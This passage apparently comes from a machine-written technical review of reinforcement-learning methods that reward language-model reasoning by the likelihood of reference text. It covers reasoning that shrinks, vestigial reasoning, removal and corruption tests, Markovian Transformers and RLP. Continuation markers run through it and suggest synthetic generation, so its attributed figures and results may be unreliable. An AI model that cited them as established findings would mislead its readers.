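| Llama, proofs | −1.2871 | −1.1124 | −1.1127 | 0.1747 | 0.0003 |
| Qwen, proofs | −1.1838 | −1.0174 | −1.0172 | 0.1664 | −0.0002 |

On MATH, Llama's log-likelihood rose by 3.42 nats per token. Supervised fine-tuning without reasoning raised it by 3.24, so the gain over that baseline was only 0.18, about 5 percent of the total rise.

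The 0.18 figure is somewhat too low, because the one-sample estimate understates the reasoning model's score but not the supervised model's. With 32 reasoning samples per question, the trained model scores −0.68, which is 0.29 nats per token above the baseline. For a five-token answer, this gap makes the right answer about 4.3 times as probable as under the baseline.

Much of the remaining rise probably comes from learning to format answers. Tang and colleagues give this explanation for the sharp improvement in log-likelihood they saw in their experiments on proofs, at the start of every run, including supervised fine-tuning.

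The small gain in log-likelihood beyond the baseline accompanies a large gap in Llama's greedy success on MATH, 43.3 percent against 14.4 percent for the supervised model. A small gain can be enough to change the greedy answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.45 and a wrong one 0.55. If reasoning swaps these probabilities, the log-likelihood of the right answer rises by only 0.2 nats, but the greedy answer changes from wrong to right.

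Tang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 20,000 maths problems with a reward from an automatic checker. Accuracy on held-out problems rose, but the log-likelihood of the reference answers didn't improve. The checker accepts many ways of writing an answer, so the total probability of all correct answers can grow without the reference version becoming more probable. A flat log-likelihood therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning has stopped improving.

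There is no accuracy measure for the proofs, and the log-likelihoods show no benefit from reasoning. After reinforcement fine-tuning, Llama's log-likelihood for a 300-token proof was only about 0.1 nats higher than after supervised fine-tuning, and Qwen's was very slightly lower.

### Reasoning that shrinks

The table shows how the average reasoning length, in tokens, changed. The count includes formatting, and the supervised models, which don't reason, have a count of 5.

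| Model and dataset | Before training | Probability reward | Log-likelihood reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 327 | 314 | 299 |
| Qwen, MATH | 222 | 429 | 381 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 355 | 340 | 437 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 218 | 481 | 533 |
| Llama, proofs | 474 | 470 | 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 | 225 | 5 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 | 59 | 14 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 | 17 | 17 |

On MATH, the reasoning became shorter early in training with the log-likelihood reward and then recovered. The binary and probability rewards produced no such dip. On proofs, the reasoning shrank quickly and never recovered.

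Bounding the reward doesn't prevent the reasoning from shrinking. Training with the average token probability, which lies between 0 and 1, also shortened the reasoning on proofs to about 9 tokens for Llama and 10 for Qwen. The probability reward preserved the length on proofs only because the model learned nothing from it.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues looked for the cause in the untrained Llama model. They sampled 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 problems and measured how the length of the reasoning correlated with the log-likelihood of the reference text. On proofs, the correlation was slightly positive but close to zero when they pooled all the samples, and clearly negative when they computed it for each problem and averaged the results.

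A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose reasoning of 100 and 200 tokens receives rewards of −20 and −22 on one problem, while reasoning of 300 and 400 tokens receives −10 and −12 on another. The shorter reasoning is better on each problem, but the pooled correlation between length and reward is +0.79. Training compares samples only within a problem, so it pushes toward shorter reasoning here, although a scatter plot of the whole batch would suggest that it pushes toward longer reasoning.

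The researchers tried three remedies. They strengthened the KL penalty to preserve the model's initial habit of reasoning at length. They also tried a penalty for short reasoning,

$$R_{\text{len}}(z) = r\,\min(|z|-\ell_0,\,0),$$

where $|z|$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $\ell_0$ is a threshold between 100 and 500. They set $r$ to roughly cancel the benefit of shrinking. If the reward had risen by 30 while the reasoning lost 300 tokens, for example, each token below the threshold would cost 0.1. Both penalties kept the reasoning longer, but the reference texts became less probable as a result.

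The third remedy, a warm start, came from a test that removed the untrained model's reasoning. The reference answer was more probable directly after the question than after the model's own reasoning, so the presence of reasoning itself seemed to do harm. To get the model used to reasoning, the researchers generated some with the untrained model, then trained the model to predict the reference text after it, without training it to produce the reasoning. Reinforcement learning from this starting point still shortened the reasoning, but its length settled at 100 to 200 tokens. The predictions were no better than those from supervised fine-tuning.

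That result weakens the simplest explanation for why the reasoning didn't help, which is that the scorer wasn't used to it. Even a model trained to predict proofs after reasoning gained nothing from the reasoning within the available computation. If the reasoning didn't help, dropping it was a sensible response to the reward, and it reduced the computation needed to run the model.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. Long reasoning may take longer to train because one reward has to guide many more tokens. That would fit the dip and recovery on MATH, but it doesn't explain why the probability reward produced no dip, and if it were right, the length penalty should have helped. Alternatively, the model may be able to do hidden reasoning in its internal layers as it works through a long reference text, but not over an answer of only a few tokens. They suggest testing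 this on datasets with answers of intermediate length.

A more mundane reason may be that the scorer predicts each part of a proof from the true text before it. After a few lines, that text makes the method clear, so reasoning can help only with the opening. This fits Ranard's finding that forecasts of technical passages helped most near the start.

### A longer run that passed supervised fine-tuning

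Tang and colleagues ran JEPO for much longer and got a better result on proofs. They trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using batches of 128 prompts for the smaller model and 64 for the larger, compared with 8 for Kwiatkowski and colleagues. Tang's group also used a learning rate 25 times lower. At both sizes, models trained with JEPO predicted held-out proofs better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning for the same number of passes through the data, and levelled off at a better score.

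This is the best evidence so far that reasoning can help a model predict proofs, but most of the learning still seems to depend on the supervised part. When the researchers reduced the weight of the prediction term to 0.01 with the 70-billion-parameter model, progress became much slower. Without the term, the score levelled off at a worse value. They suggest that reasoning about a proof tends to be a rough outline, so the model still has to learn to turn it into a full proof.

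JEPO's lead may not come from the content of the outlines either, because varied reasoning during training could reduce overfitting even if the reasoning were irrelevant. JEPO shows the model each proof after several different pieces of reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning shows it the same prompt and proof every time. Tang and colleagues mention that the changing reasoning adds diversity to training. Replacing each outline at test time with one written for a different theorem would show whether the trained model uses the outline's content.

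### How useless reasoning survives

Useless reasoning can shrink during training, or it can persist as what some researchers call vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that no longer serve a purpose.

Suppose the model includes some optional phrase with probability $q$, and let $u$ be the logit that sets this probability. If the average reward is $R_1$ with the phrase and $R_0$ without it, the expected reward changes with $u$ at the rate

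$$\frac{dJ}{du}=q(1-q)(R_1-R_0).$$

Early in training, the phrase may be useful. For instance, a model that predicts loan decisions might do better when it first writes down the applicant's income. Training then makes the phrase common. Later, the model may learn to read the income directly from the prompt. The phrase then no longer helps ($R_1=R_0$), but the expected update does not remove it.

A phrase can also become common by chance. Every token in a sample shares the sample's advantage, so a useless phrase becomes more probable whenever it appears in the better samples of a group. These effects cancel on average, but may not in a run of limited length.

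The form of the reward affects how much useless text remains after training. Under a raw log-likelihood reward, text that slightly lowers the likelihood has $R_1<R_0$, and training gradually removes it. A piecewise reward can leave it in place. With VR-CLI's thresholds, filler that makes a chapter 20 nats less probable doesn't reduce the reward if the plan stays within the same range. Some of the generic advice in Gurung and Lapata's story plans may have remained for this reason.

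Text that has no effect remains under either reward unless the developer adds a length penalty. But a length penalty also encourages the model to compress its reasoning into a form that people find harder to read.

### What each test can show

Most tests of the reasoning change it and then score the reference text again with the same scorer.

| Test | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
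| Remove the reasoning | Whether the model needs it now | A model that always reasoned in training may handle the new prompt badly |
| Cut it short | Where the useful part lies | An early step may pay off only later |
| Corrupt it | Whether its details matter | Garbled text may disturb the scorer by itself |
| Swap in reasoning for another prompt | Whether its content fits this prompt | Wrong reasoning can mislead, which exaggerates the difference |
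| Score an unrelated text | Whether the reasoning is a generic hint | The result depends on how unrelated the text is |
| Train another model without reasoning | Whether learning to reason gave a better model | Equal data and equal computation can give different answers |

Swapping is especially useful for story plans, because the replacement has the same format and about the same length as the original. Suppose a chapter has a log-likelihood of −6,000 without a plan, −5,992 with a plan for a different novel, −5,980 with a plan for another chapter of the same novel, and −5,970 with its own plan. Of the 30-nat gain, 8 would come from generic advice and format, 12 from the novel's names and style, and 10 from details of the chapter.

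A removal test can produce a striking result that is entirely an artefact. *Reward Design for Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Navigation Policies*, a Stanford student report by Wang, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model that predicts a car's path over the next six seconds. The model takes a camera image, writes reasoning and outputs the path as 24 points. The error is the average distance between the predicted points and the true ones.

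Before reinforcement learning, the error was almost the same with and without reasoning (6.840 and 6.841 metres) on the 336 scenes where both versions wrote all 24 points. The overall errors were 6.33 metres with reasoning and 4.31 without it, but these figures are not directly comparable. Without reasoning, the model usually stopped early, and the error covered only the points it had written, which were nearer and so easier to predict.

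The reasoning in this model had little chance to help because it took up about 112 of roughly 2,293 tokens, and earlier training had taught the model to choose a manoeuvre, such as a turn, not to work out distances.

Wang then trained the model with several rewards, one run per reward, using GRPO with 16 samples per prompt. Each average below has a standard error of about 0.1 metres.

| Reward | Average error (metres) |
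|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.33 |
| Minus the error | 6.08 |
| Improvement over no reasoning | 6.10 |
| Exponential of minus the error | 6.20 |
| Gain in probability of landing near the true points | 6.37 |
| Gain in log-density of the true path | 6.40 |

Rewards based on the error and on the improvement give the same GRPO advantages, because the error without reasoning cancels within each group. Any difference between the two runs must therefore come from chance, so their near tie does not support the report's conclusion that rewarding the reasoning's contribution brings no benefit.

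The negative error is related to its exponential as log-likelihood is to probability. Using the raw negative error did 0.12 metres better than using its exponential, but this is only weak support for the raw form because it comes from single runs. None of the runs changed the model much, since each covered only about a ninth of the data.

The last reward failed because Wang had trained its scorer only on states without reasoning, a problem that can affect any frozen scorer. The scorer was a small added network that estimated the probability density of the true path from the model's internal state. Its estimates tracked accuracy well on states without reasoning. On states with reasoning, its own predicted path was off by about 31 metres instead of 6.5, and the reward averaged roughly −1,390 nats because those states differed so much from its training data. A large loss in a removal test can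 likewise mean that inputs with reasoning differ from the scorer's training data, even when the reasoning is good.

### Scoring the reasoning step by step

Cutting the reasoning at several points shows where the answer becomes predictable. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divided reasoning into steps of about equal length and computed $\ell_k$, the log-likelihood per token of the correct answer after the first $k$ steps. A step gets credit only if it beats every earlier score:

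$$\Delta_k=\max\big(0,\;\ell_k-\max_{j<k}\ell_j\big).$$

Suppose the score is −2.0 without reasoning and −1.8, −1.9, −0.6 and −0.6 after four steps. The steps get credits of 0.2, 0, 1.2 and 0, so the third accounts for most of the improvement. In the data, most steps added little or nothing, only 4 percent had a gain above 0.5, and longer reasoning contained a smaller share of useful steps.

Li and colleagues used these scores in training. When a correct response was longer than the typical correct response to the same problem, they penalised its least useful steps most. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average response length across six benchmarks fell from 9,988 to 4,367 tokens, while accuracy rose from 42.3 to 46.5 percent. For a 7-billion-parameter model, response length halved and accuracy rose by 1.7 points.

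So these models could do without much of their reasoning, or could at least learn to. But some steps with a gain of zero may still have been useful. In a long calculation, the early steps may be necessary for the last one even if they leave the answer as uncertain as before. Deleting a single step and letting the model continue from there would test this more directly.

### Taking away the question

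Some designs build a test of the reasoning into training. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), the model reads the question and writes reasoning of limited length, and the scorer then predicts the answer from that reasoning without seeing the question. "Markovian" means that the next output depends only on the current state, which here is the reasoning.

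With $z'$ for reasoning from a frozen copy of the original model, $\pi_0$, the reward is

$$R=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid z)-\log\pi_0(y\mid z').$$

Training standardises this raw reward within each group. All samples in a group share the same $z'$, so the second term affects only the logged curve. Because the copy never changes, that curve also includes everything the scorer learns about the answers.

The table gives the accuracy of models trained with the question hidden or visible. The last column is for models trained with the question hidden and without the prediction term.

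| Dataset | Before training (%) | Question hidden (%) | Question visible (%) | Hidden, no prediction term (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 | 62.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 | 79.3 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 | 46.6 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 40.7 |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 81.0 |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, with most of the drop on MMLU. The comparison with the untrained model is less reliable because that model scored 21.4 percent on MMLU, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so part of the improvement must come from learning how to answer at all. The last column is better evidence about the reasoning because the models in that column improved greatly without direct training on the reference answers.

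Viteri and colleagues then corrupted the reasoning by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting off the beginning or end. They compared how far the answer's log-likelihood fell for models trained with the question hidden and for models trained with it visible. On Wikipedia passages, where the models had 50 tokens of reasoning to help predict the next 100 tokens of text, the hidden-question model lost an average of 0.24 nats more than the visible-question model with 20 percent corruption and 0.98 nats more with full corruption. Its accuracy also fell 25 percentage points more on ARC-Challenge and about 5 points more on GSM8K.

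Deleting the reasoning leaves one model with the question and the other with nothing, so a larger loss for the second model is partly built into the design. The test confirms that the reasoning carries information the model needs, but reasoning that only copied out the question would carry information too. The addition task gives stronger evidence. Replacing 20 percent of the characters there destroyed about half of the correct answers for both models, so even the model that could see the numbers relied on its written sums.

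Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's reasoning on GSM8K to three other models. As Llama's training went on, the correct answers became more probable under those models too, including GPT-2, which is much smaller and weaker. The other models weren't being trained, so they can't have learned the reference answers during the run. This rules out a code that only Llama can use. It doesn't show that the reasoning produced the answer, since Llama might have computed the answer internally and then written a justification. The researchers acknowledge this limit and claim only that the reasoning is sufficient for the answer.

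### Training equally long without reasoning

RLP, a method from Hatamizadeh and colleagues, builds the removal test into its reward, which measures how much better the model predicts text with reasoning than a lagged copy does without it. If the model gets better at predicting text in general, the copy eventually catches up and the logged reward falls back. A lasting positive reward is therefore stronger evidence that the reasoning helps than it would be if the copy were frozen.

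How far the lagged copy moves from the original model depends on the length of the run. Each update gives the copy's old parameters a weight of 99.9 percent, so after 200 steps the original model still has a weight of $0.999^{200}$, or about 82 percent. Hatamizadeh and colleagues used 200-step runs for several comparisons, and in those runs the lagged copy was almost frozen.

Those comparisons are valuable because they include models trained without reasoning but with equal data and computation. All the models started from the same 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The scores are averages over maths and science benchmarks.

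| Training | Text used (tokens) | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.2 |
| Next-token prediction, equal data | 170 million | 35.0 |
| Next-token prediction, equal computation | 6 billion | 38.0 |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.4 |

RLP spends most of its computation on writing reasoning, so the model without reasoning could be trained on 35 times as much text with the same amount of computation. It still finished 5.3 points behind RLP, so extra computation alone can't explain RLP's lead.

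The test measures whether practising reasoning improves a model's scores on benchmarks that let it reason before it answers. Only RLP gave the model that practice, so some of its lead over next-token prediction may come from learning how to use a reasoning format. Results after further training support this explanation. In a separate comparison on general text, the RLP model scored 36.0 percent and the next-token model 30.9. After both went through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths problems, they scored 42.5 and 39.9, which halved the lead. With a 12-billion-parameter model, RLP's lead over ordinary pretraining shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8.

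Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RLP with an earlier method that gives a binary reward, based on whether the reasoning leads to a correct prediction of the next token. With equal computation, RLP scored 42.9 percent and the earlier method 35.7 percent. This result favours the raw reward, but the earlier method also trains only on tokens that are hard for a helper model to predict, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

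Long reasoning was useful in RLP, unlike in the experiments on proofs. With a limit of 64 tokens of reasoning, the average score was 11.5 percent, far below the untrained model, while a limit of 2,048 tokens gave 42.2 percent. The contrast may arise because RLP's target was a single token from each document, so the model could not do part of its reasoning while predicting a longer target. That fits the idea that written reasoning helps most before short answers, although the two sets of experiments also differed in their models, prompts and gradients.
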